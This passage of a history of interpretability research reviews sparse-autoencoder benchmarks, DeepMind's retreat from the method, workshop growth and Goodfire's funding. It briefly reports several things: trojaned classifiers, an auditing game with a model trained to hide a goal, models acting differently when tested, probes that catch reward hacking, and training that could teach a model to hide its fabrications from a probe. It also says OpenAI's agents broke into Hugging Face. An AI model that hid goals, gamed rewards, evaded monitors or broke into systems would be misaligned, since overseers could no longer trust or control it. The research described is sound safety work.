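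Shrinkage and dead entries were real faults, so reducing them was a real gain. But the two numbers were a proxy metric, a measurement that is easy to make and stands in for the real goal. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations. It would need only one active entry per token and make no errors, but it would explain nothing.

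Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable, and they did not know why. A researcher who looked only at those metrics would have adopted the penalty.

Reconstruction error can also be a misleading proxy in tests where the correct features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which a TopK design recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4 per cent with 50. More active entries normally reduce reconstruction error, so that score alone could have favoured the worse dictionary. But artificial data is simpler than language, and the experiment does not show which setting is best for a real model.

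If activations had one natural breakdown into features, one might expect the error to level off at the right number of dictionary entries. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth curve with no such bend, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary.

The leading teams knew that sparse autoencoders were hard to evaluate. Bricken and colleagues had spent "quite some time" looking for a satisfactory metric without finding one, and judged their dictionaries partly by reading the features. Gao and colleagues tested whether each of 61 expected properties, such as the language of a text, had a matching feature. They also criticised the automated scores for feature descriptions. One feature responded to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored highly. Their alternative checked for such false matches but could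 describe only simple word patterns.

### Why so many people joined

The technical case for SAEs came before the institutions that promoted them. In 2021, Olah had already named superposition as a main obstacle to circuits research. Anthropic's researchers and the five outsiders had different employers and funders, but arrived at the same method. The two groups were not fully independent, because both were responding to Anthropic's toy models and the outsiders' early report was public. Still, one would expect this kind of convergence if a technical problem was driving the work.

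Researchers had already taken up SAEs before Golden Gate Claude was released. Neuronpedia had turned to them two months earlier, and OpenAI's paper appeared so soon after Golden Gate Claude that its experiments must already have been under way. The demonstration probably mattered more for recruitment, since few people outside the field would read about sparsity penalties, but anyone with a Claude account could talk to a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

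In the retrospective *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher agarriga attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the number of excited young people he mentored. This is one colleague's impression, but it fits the way newcomers entered the field, through mentors who suggested their first problems. Nanda also co-authored Gemma Scope, so his students and many others could use dictionaries his team had made.

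Low cost also helped. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so someone on a small stipend could use the method. Dictionaries for larger models cost far more, and students who wanted to study them depended on companies releasing them for free. Google's choice of which models to release dictionaries for therefore influenced which models outsiders examined. Work done on a small budget could also lead to research at a large company. Cunningham, whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported, had co-authored Anthropic's paper on Claude by May 2024.

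The convenient metric better explains what many researchers did after choosing SAEs than why they chose them, since the founding papers relied on other evidence and included explicit doubts about the metric. Someone with a new encoder could show an improvement within weeks, but testing whether SAEs helped with a practical problem first required finding a suitable problem and a fair baseline. Researchers made those comparisons on a large scale only later, and several results were disappointing.

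## 2022–2025: Benchmarks with practical tasks, and the retreat from sparse autoencoders

Some researchers asked for practical tests before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular. In *Toward Transparent AI* (July 2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the inner parts of neural networks, and called the state of the field "largely unproductive". They mainly complained that the field had produced few tools that engineers could use to find and fix faults.

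Räuker and colleagues thought that researchers too often treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. For example, if a generated picture that activates a neuron looks like a dog, someone may call the neuron a dog detector without testing that claim. Correctly predicting how the neuron responds to new pictures is better evidence, but Räuker and colleagues wanted methods that help people do something useful, such as finding an unknown fault. They also asked researchers to test their methods on randomly chosen neurons and tasks, because a method that works on hand-picked examples may fail on anything complicated.

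One way to run such a test is to plant a flaw in a network and see whether a method helps people find it. The test then has a known right answer, which most tests of saliency maps had lacked. Räuker and colleagues hoped that benchmarks and competitions at well-known venues would speed up interpretability research, as ImageNet had sped up image classification.

### A competition to find planted flaws

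Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review, organised a competition of this kind for SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The organisers used an ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. A smiley-face patch, for example, made the network label almost any picture "bullfrog". Other triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork, or a style applied to the whole picture, such as a jelly-bean texture.

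Entrants produced ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans that the organisers had disclosed. Crowd workers then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. The best result before the competition was 49 per cent, and an entry by Jieun Yun's team beat it.

Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, using any method they liked. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three, and the other identified one. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

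The two entries with perfect scores, from Yun's team and from Angus Nicolson, both used comparisons with a network that had no trojans. If the trojaned network links "punching bag" with potted plants and the clean one does not, the potted plant is probably the trigger. This method was sensible for the competition, but someone auditing a new language model will seldom have a clean copy to compare it with.

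None of the entries used circuits or SAEs. Nicolson's entry extended the concept directions that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, and another was a form of feature visualisation. By the time the results appeared in April 2024, most mechanistic researchers had moved from image classifiers to language models, so the competition probably had little effect on them.

### Steering and detection against simple methods

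In January 2025 a team based mainly at Stanford compared SAEs with much simpler methods in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They studied two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained each concept. Methods that needed training could use 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

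The simplest of these methods subtracts one average from another:

*d* = average of *h* with the concept − average of *h* without it

Here *h* is the list of activations for a token. To detect the concept in a new text, researchers compute the dot product *d*·*h*. To steer the model towards the concept, they replace *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. With an SAE, *d* is a dictionary entry whose description matches the concept.

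In the steering test, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, or 0 if any of the three was 0. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A model that answered every question with remarks about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore do badly, even if it was fluent.

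| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
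| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

These are averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which learns one direction for both tasks.

SAEs were far worse than prompting at steering, and also worse than difference-in-means, a subtraction that takes minutes to compute. The linear probe was even worse than SAEs at steering, although it was one of the best detectors. A direction that can be used to detect a concept in text evidently need not be good for making the model write about it.

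Much of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from bad descriptions of their entries, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledged. When they used the training examples to choose an entry, instead of relying on its automatic description, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did almost as well, so many of the texts must have contained words that revealed the concept. Better-chosen entries did not improve steering, however.

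The steering test also favoured prompting, because developers train chat models to follow requests and mentioning a bridge is an easy request. Researchers are more likely to need steering when a prompt would not work, for instance to stop a model from behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that ought to favour SAEs. They trained probes to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline came from a front page. Ordinary probes used a model's activations directly, while SAE probes used only the dictionary entries, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two answers. If those entries stood for real concepts, an SAE probe should need fewer training examples and be less affected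 by misleading data.

The team tested this with 113 datasets, mainly on a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and added random errors to as many as half of the training examples. For eight of the datasets, they also trained the probes on one kind of text and tested them on another.

They compared the methods as a practitioner would, by trying several kinds of probe on each dataset, keeping the one that did best on validation data, and measuring it on separate test data. They then checked whether the test score improved when SAE probes were among the options. This guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

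With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. The conclusion was the same when data were scarce or unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the text was unfamiliar, validation data would have been a poor basis for choosing a probe, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. SAEs again gave no overall advantage.

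Interpretable features may not generalise, as a feature for "living room" shows. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Its description was not exactly wrong, but it gave no indication that the feature worked only in English.

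Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Anthropic had used a single dataset, and its ordinary probes may have been too weak. Its SAE probes used each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text, a method that works badly on raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that this trick raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when the ordinary probes saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the choice of baseline.

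SAEs did better at revealing faults in the data. One SAE entry, which responded to ungrammatical text, often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. When three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from about a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe also pointed to mislabelled sentences, so SAEs were not essential for noticing the problem. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than the probe, although the team had trained both on the faulty labels.

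### Whether better proxy scores helped

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined whether competition to improve sparsity and reconstruction error had made SAEs more useful, which neither of the studies above focused on. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including those two and new tests closer to practical use.

One of the new tests starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on their gender. Researchers set a few gender-related entries to zero, which should make the classifier more accurate about professions. This works only if those entries capture most of the information about gender and little else.

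Another test measures feature absorption, a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. A text about a pig should activate two entries, "pig" and "mammal". If the "pig" entry also carries the information that a pig is a mammal, one active entry is enough and the sparsity score improves. The "mammal" entry then comes to mean "mammals except pigs". Someone who relied on it to find every mention of a mammal would miss some without knowing why.

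The results were mixed. The original 2023 design had some of the worst reconstructions, and every newer design also beat it on absorption, removing gender, and two other tests of whether separate concepts have separate entries. Competition over proxy scores had therefore produced some real improvements.

Among the newer designs, however, the proxy was a poor guide. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, had slightly worse reconstructions than the leading designs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and the automatic descriptions, but for most designs they worsened absorption and made it harder to remove gender cleanly.

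Kantamneni and colleagues had looked for a similar trend in probing. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other, so a high score does not show that SAEs are worth using. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks. The tests also cover only concepts with labelled data, which are a small part of what an SAE's dictionary contains. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at removing gender information disappeared in a much smaller model.

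### One benchmark for circuits and concepts

In April 2025 a larger group, including mechanistic researchers and several people from the BlackboxNLP community, released *MIB*, a benchmark for more than one kind of method (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). They call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and their claim was that a method should locate the parts or concepts that cause a model's behaviour. The tasks included arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John, which researchers had studied heavily, and multiple-choice questions, which they had mostly neglected.

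In the circuits part of the benchmark, a method ranks the connections in a model by importance. Researchers keep the top-ranked connections and give the rest the activations they would have on an altered input. They then compute

faithfulness = (*m* circuit − *m* empty) / (*m* full − *m* empty)

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered input. If *m* is 5.0 for the full model, 1.0 with every connection altered and 4.2 for the circuit, its faithfulness is 0.8. Researchers repeat this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards, and average the distance from 1. This prevents anyone from winning by choosing a convenient size.

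The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that uses the averaging from integrated gradients. Its average distance was between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It sometimes beat the exact procedure it approximates, perhaps because that procedure is so slow that researchers had to run it on fewer examples.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular concept inside a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. Researchers run it on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copy the activations that supposedly represent the carried digit into the run on 17 + 25. If these are the right activations, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

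The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect in the smaller Gemma model, averaged over layers, for two of the concepts.

| What researchers swapped | Position of the right answer | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from examples (DAS) | 77 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 53 |
| Selected SAE entries | 51 | 49 |
| All activations in the layer | 44 | 49 |

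Distributed alignment search (DAS) came first, which is unsurprising because it adjusts its directions to maximise the score that the benchmark reports. Atticus Geiger, who co-led the project, had helped to invent DAS. The comparison between neurons and SAE entries is fairer, because the researchers selected both with the same procedure and examples. SAEs did not provide better units than neurons here, although they are meant to. No method clearly found a carried digit, and the models may not use one.

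The BlackboxNLP workshop then used the benchmark for a shared task, an open contest in which teams work on the same problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams took part, with ten methods between them. Some circuit scores improved when teams combined several attribution methods or dropped connections whose effect changed from sample to sample, but no method scored best on every measure. Many entries covered only some of the models, possibly because the teams lacked computing power.

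One team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search (DAS) and raised the score for locating a city's country in a Llama model from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method could learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang had designed control tasks for the same problem in probes six years earlier. No team entered an improved sparse autoencoder. With only four teams, the contest was unlikely to redirect interpretability research as ImageNet had redirected computer vision, though its leaderboard stayed open.

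### Searching without knowing the answer

In AxBench, the probing study and MIB, researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. A safety auditor may not know what to look for or have any labelled examples. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested that situation in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

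An ordinary probe is little help at the start of such a search, but an SAE lets an auditor see which dictionary entries are active while the model answers, read their descriptions and follow up anything odd. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which is otherwise critical of the team's own work on SAEs, lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. The others include finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead.

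The game was also closer than the benchmarks to safety funders' stated reason for supporting interpretability, which was to find aims that a model conceals. But researchers had planted the goal in the game, and a goal that arose by itself in ordinary training might be harder to recognise. An auditor who succeeded with an SAE might also have found the goal by questioning the model or reading its training data.

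### Google DeepMind reduces its work on SAEs

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, published negative results on SAEs and said it would give them lower priority. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs had also done poorly at unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, without damaging the rest of the model.

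agarriga remembers this announcement as the moment when enthusiasm turned, and describes the team as stopping its work on SAEs. That is slightly too strong. Google DeepMind did not consider the technique useless, but thought that it did not justify so much of the field's effort. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The team also reviewed its work in 2024. It had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, but in the first six months after Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" it learned little about whether they could. Its new SAE designs reduced reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team concluded that it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on concrete tasks.

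This is one of the clearest statements by researchers that a metric misdirected them. The team made this judgement in hindsight, in a document that recommends concrete tasks for the whole field, so the story supports the team's argument. Work on reconstruction also produced the dictionaries that later researchers needed for their tests. But the team was criticising its own earlier choices, and the SAEBench results are consistent with that criticism.

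Researchers kept making saliency maps after 2018 even though the maps had failed tests. Failed tests may have had more effect on SAEs because the people who ran them had also helped to build the method. Nanda, whose mentoring had helped to make SAEs popular, was a senior co-author of both SAEBench and the probing study, and had advised Wu and colleagues on choosing SAE features. His team did not need outside critics to convince it, and it had alternatives that took far less work than a dictionary, such as a probe or a difference of averages.

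Funding does not explain the change well, because the institutions that had helped SAEs to grow also paid for some of the strongest evidence against them. Open Philanthropy supported AxBench, SAEBench and several of the researchers behind MIB, after years of paying for training and research that had helped SAEs to spread. SAEBench and the probing study both came out of MATS, the programme through which many newcomers had started in mechanistic interpretability. These institutions may have made the retreat easier, because a young researcher could publish a negative result about SAEs without leaving the field.

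Other researchers had different reasons. Lee Sharkey had co-written one of the first reports on SAEs, but he and his group gave them up because of theoretical doubts about how models represent concepts. They turned to splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues raised another doubt. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for trained models. Similar checks had exposed weaknesses in saliency maps and probes in 2018. agarriga thinks the result reflects problems with the automatic descriptions more than with SAEs. This is plausible, but many claims about SAEs had relied on those descriptions.

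### Replies and new results

Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that the benchmarks test what supervised methods do best. Someone who already has 144 examples of a concept should learn a direction from them, and DeepMind now gives similar advice. But this objection doesn't explain every poor result for SAEs. In MIB, neurons did better than SAE entries without any more supervision, and in the probing study every method used the same labels.

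It is harder to say how much the results depended on weak early versions of SAEs. AxBench relied on automatic descriptions that often missed abstract concepts, and for the smaller Gemma model it used SAEs trained on a version of the model without instruction training. Matryoshka SAEs had only appeared in December 2024. agarriga calls the retreat an overcorrection, but admits that SAEs did not help in their own research. In agarriga's view, an SAE can be useful even when it reconstructs activations badly, as long as researchers keep track of what it misses. They can add the reconstruction error to a circuit as a separate part, and if that part matters, the SAE has left out something important.

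In 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who had all worked on MIB, where SAEs had fallen short, argued that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal of AxBench along similar lines. When they used supervision to select and label features, SAEs came close to LoRA's reference score on the benchmark. In the original results, LoRA's steering score had been almost four times that of SAEs.

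Supervised selection gives up part of the original advantage of SAEs, which was that nobody had to specify concepts in advance. The 2026 result shows that the dictionaries contain better steering directions than the first test found, but it doesn't show that developers should start with an SAE when they want to steer a model towards a known concept, since LoRA itself had scored well below prompting in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that successful steering may not require very sparse features, although the field had spent a year treating sparsity as one of its two main measures.

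Enthusiasm for SAEs clearly fell in 2025, but it is much less clear that research output did. *CE-Bench* (2025) added another SAE benchmark six months after DeepMind's announcement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the benchmarks themselves in May 2026, the same month that Jørgensen and Hansen published their rebuttal. Determining whether fewer people were working on SAEs would require counting papers from before and after March 2025, and even a rising count might reflect projects that students had begun before the announcement.

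## 2024–2026: Crowded workshops, venture capital and public money

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fell in 2025, but interest in interpretability as a whole kept growing. The growth is clearest at a mechanistic interpretability workshop held at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026.

### From 140 submissions to about 800

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received over 140 submissions in 2024 and accepted 93, about two thirds. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for the 2026 meeting, reports that more than 600 people attended in 2025. The 2026 meeting took place in Seoul in July. It received about 800 submissions and accepted fewer than 200, according to social-media posts.

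If those figures are right, submissions rose more than fivefold in two years while acceptances only about doubled. But the posts gave conflicting acceptance rates of under 20 per cent, under 25 per cent and 44 per cent. Fewer than 200 acceptances from 800 submissions is a rate of under 25 per cent, while a rate of 44 per cent with the same number of acceptances would mean at most about 450 submissions. The posts are not an official count, so they give only a rough idea of how much harder it had become to get a paper accepted.

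ICML itself reportedly accepted 26.6 per cent of papers that year, which would be about 6,360 of the 23,918 submissions reported in Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). The workshop's acceptance rate was lower, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Because the workshop was non-archival, the organisers' call, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. Researchers could therefore resubmit a finished paper with almost no extra work. A one-day workshop also has limited space, so its acceptance rate falls as submissions rise, even if the papers are just as good.

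The organisers had five weeks between the deadline and the decisions. If each paper received three reviews, they needed about 2,400 reviews, and they were still advertising for reviewers a month before the deadline. Reviews done at that scale and speed are probably noisier than the main conference's, so a rejection may be weak evidence about a paper's quality.

The crowding led to a call for a separate interpretability conference, which could offer more space and, if its papers were archival, more credit to their authors. But mechanistic and NLP researchers had lost track of each other's work when they published in different places, and a new conference might cause the same problem. Distill's editors had also learned that employers do not automatically respect a new venue.

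The crowd at the NeurIPS workshop was much larger than the number of specialists. In 2025 Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability startup Goodfire, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on the subject full time. Unless Ho was counting very narrowly, most attendees were students or had other main interests.

### Two chairs and 247 proposals

The workshop in Seoul was one of 44 that ICML's two workshop chairs chose from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) explains how they chose. They accepted 18 per cent, lower than the rate reported for papers at the main conference.

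One of the two chairs read each proposal and ruled out those with shortcomings, such as unconfirmed speakers or doubtful relevance to ICML, which left about 70. The chairs then compared proposals on similar topics, reread them all and chose the final list over several video calls, without outside reviewers. They were confident that all 70 would have made great workshops, and they admit that some final decisions reflected their "personal taste as scientists". They decided case by case whether to let the organisers of an earlier workshop return or give a new group a chance at the same topic.

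Unlike random disagreement between reviewers, the ICML chairs' choices consistently worked against a fashionable topic. At least 60 proposals, nearly a quarter of the total, had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these to leave room for other topics.

Interpretability got one workshop of its own and a share of another, on compositional learning. Neu and Paquette do not say how many interpretability proposals they rejected, so it is unclear from their list whether they favoured the subject or held it back. Rejecting the mechanistic workshop would have left hundreds of authors without an obvious place at ICML to show early work. It would probably have changed where they presented more than what they studied, because the same workshop had met at NeurIPS seven months earlier.

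### What the calls for papers asked for

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave authors little direction. In 2025 its organisers asked for papers that help people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of what would count (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, but did not require authors to take a side.

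The Actionable Interpretability workshop, first held at ICML in 2025, had a more definite aim. Its organisers asked for practical uses of interpretability against problems such as hallucinations and bias, including in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. They also asked for realistic benchmarks for large models in use, and for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which had beaten sparse autoencoders at steering in AxBench a few months earlier. Papers arguing that interpretability should not aim to be actionable were also invited.

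Many authors evidently responded to the call with work they already had. Reviewers marked 22 per cent of the submissions as "not actionable enough", according to Papernotes' *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a summary of a later paper. Some of the other 78 per cent may also have been existing work that happened to fit, so the figure does not show how many authors changed their plans.

*Is interpretability for control or for science*, an attendee's account, says the workshop's closing panel was asked how interpretability researchers could interest other researchers, given that they often think the field isn't very useful. One panellist answered, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join. This fits the submission figures but doesn't address the question, because a field can attract many people without being useful to anyone outside it.

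In October 2026 the workshop moved to COLM, a conference on language models. *Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026* (Actionable Interpretability Workshop, 2026) calls for contributions that "move beyond theoretical analysis" and demonstrate concrete improvements. This demand for practical results came from inside the field. The seven organisers include Marius Mosbach, who had measured how much other NLP researchers used interpretability work, and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had co-written the history of the word "mechanistic". Two others work at Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

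Another organiser, Hadas Orgad, and 11 co-authors turned the workshop's theme into a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad and colleagues, 2026), which ICML accepted for its main conference. The paper draws partly on the 2025 discussions. According to its checklist, which any reviewer could apply, a successful method should beat standard baselines such as prompting, work across different settings and random seeds, and avoid damaging a model's other abilities. Any explanations it produces should be useful to their intended audience.

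In 2026, BlackboxNLP introduced a special track for papers that try to reproduce established results. The organisers noted that popular methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks, and they cited interpretability illusions like the one in BERT. They asked for papers of up to six pages that include controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and test the results on other models and data. The workshop also had a Reproducibility Challenge with its own deadline.

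According to the call, this kind of work is usually hard to publish. A student who spends three months confirming a known result gets less credit than one who proposes a new sparse autoencoder, even if the confirmation is more useful to other researchers. The track reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because it offers only a short workshop paper. Unlike most calls for papers, this one is for a type of paper that is easy to count, so comparing the number of replications before and after 2026 would give a fair idea of whether it worked.

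### Venture capital

In April 2025 the interpretability laboratory Goodfire, then less than a year old, raised $50 million from investors led by Menlo Ventures (Pillsbury, 2025). The investors included Anthropic, which employed Chris Olah.

Goodfire said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it would spend the money on research and on Ember, a platform that gives customers direct access to a model's internal features. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures wanted to help companies understand, guide and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

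In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, Amodei expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought it unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. He hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal problems such as deception or a tendency to seek power. Developers could then scan a model, train it to correct the problem and scan it again.

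In an essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast in the essay was less ambitious. He bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. The 2027 target seems intended more to hurry people up than to predict when the work would be done.

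Amodei asked other companies, especially Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to spend more on interpretability. As a commercial reason to do so, he said Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage in industries where customers value explanations. Some mortgage lenders, for example, can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. He urged academics to join the field because much of the work needs little computing power. He also wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, but thought it too early to make such tests compulsory.

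Amodei had an interest in the matter because he had invested in interpretability and ran a company that sells AI. He thanked Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, and Olah for comments on the essay. The essay, the investment and the company's research came from a small group of people who already agreed, though this does not make the argument wrong.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy had commissioned Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems, also took part. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says its platform can be used for "intentional design", which is using a model's internals to control what it learns and how it behaves. It also describes using the platform to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models. Goodfire reported finding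 a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by reverse-engineering a biological model.

Goodfire's example of intentional design was a language model that it trained to hallucinate half as often, using signals from the model's internals. This kind of training is controversial. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training rewards the model for a low reading. The model may learn to stop making things up, or it may learn to represent its fabrications in a way the probe no longer detects, which would make the probe useless. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Dan Balsam of Goodfire agreed that the techniques were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet. They also argued that AI was advancing so fast that every possible route to control should be explored, and that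 the risk depends on the details of the method.

By autumn 2026 Goodfire was selling Silico, a product with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. That September it published a method for catching reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, quickly enough to monitor models as they run. Goodfire credits its researchers with pioneering sparse autoencoders, but it used probes, which are simpler and older, to detect reward hacking.

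### Did investors change the research?

The sums are large for the field. Goodfire's two rounds totaled $200 million, almost eight times Open Philanthropy's general support for Redwood Research between 2021 and 2023. But the size of these sums is not evidence that anyone changed what they studied.

The order of events suggests that investors mostly expanded work that Goodfire had already chosen. Goodfire had been mapping the features of large Llama models since 2024, and it published a study of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in February 2025, two months before the first of these rounds. It had also reduced hallucinations before it announced the second round, and it then used part of that money to invest more in training. The investors may have picked Goodfire because they liked its direction, and Goodfire may also have made its earlier choices to attract them.

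There is better evidence that Goodfire changed where people worked. The company writes that McGrath left a research team at Google DeepMind to join it and that other employees put academic careers on hold. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted 800 pictures by hand for *Curve Detectors*, now works there, as does Atticus Geiger, who had helped lead MIB. Goodfire started a fellowship programme in October 2025. When experienced researchers move to one company, their students and collaborators may follow, even if the company doesn't direct research elsewhere.

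Venture money also funded basic research. Goodfire says it still invests in such work, and Cammarata wrote a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be easier to read than most people think. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that AI researchers responded with both praise and scepticism. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. An investor hoping for a large return may be willing to fund an ambitious idea that a customer would not pay for.

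Accidents can also create demand for interpretability. OpenAI became interested in Goodfire because it needed to explain a failure, not because of a workshop or benchmark. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand that summer's security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, and the company explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. This was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

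### Governments and foundations

Public money mostly paid for equipment and broad programmes. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern University. The project's shared servers hold large open models. Researchers send code for an experiment, such as swapping one attention head's activation, and the servers run it and return the results. This lets small laboratories study models too large for their own machines.

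The grant was for infrastructure, and users could choose their own experiments. It may still favour research on activations, because that becomes cheaper while training a large model from scratch remains as expensive as before.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, includes an item on interpretability, control and robustness. It presents unpredictable AI as a problem for defence and national security, and recommends a technology programme led by DARPA with help from the National Science Foundation and a centre in the Commerce Department. DARPA had launched its explanation programme in 2016 out of much the same worry, but with contracts, teams and a schedule from the start. The Action Plan provided no money of its own, so it shows political support for interpretability but is much weaker evidence of influence than a funded call.

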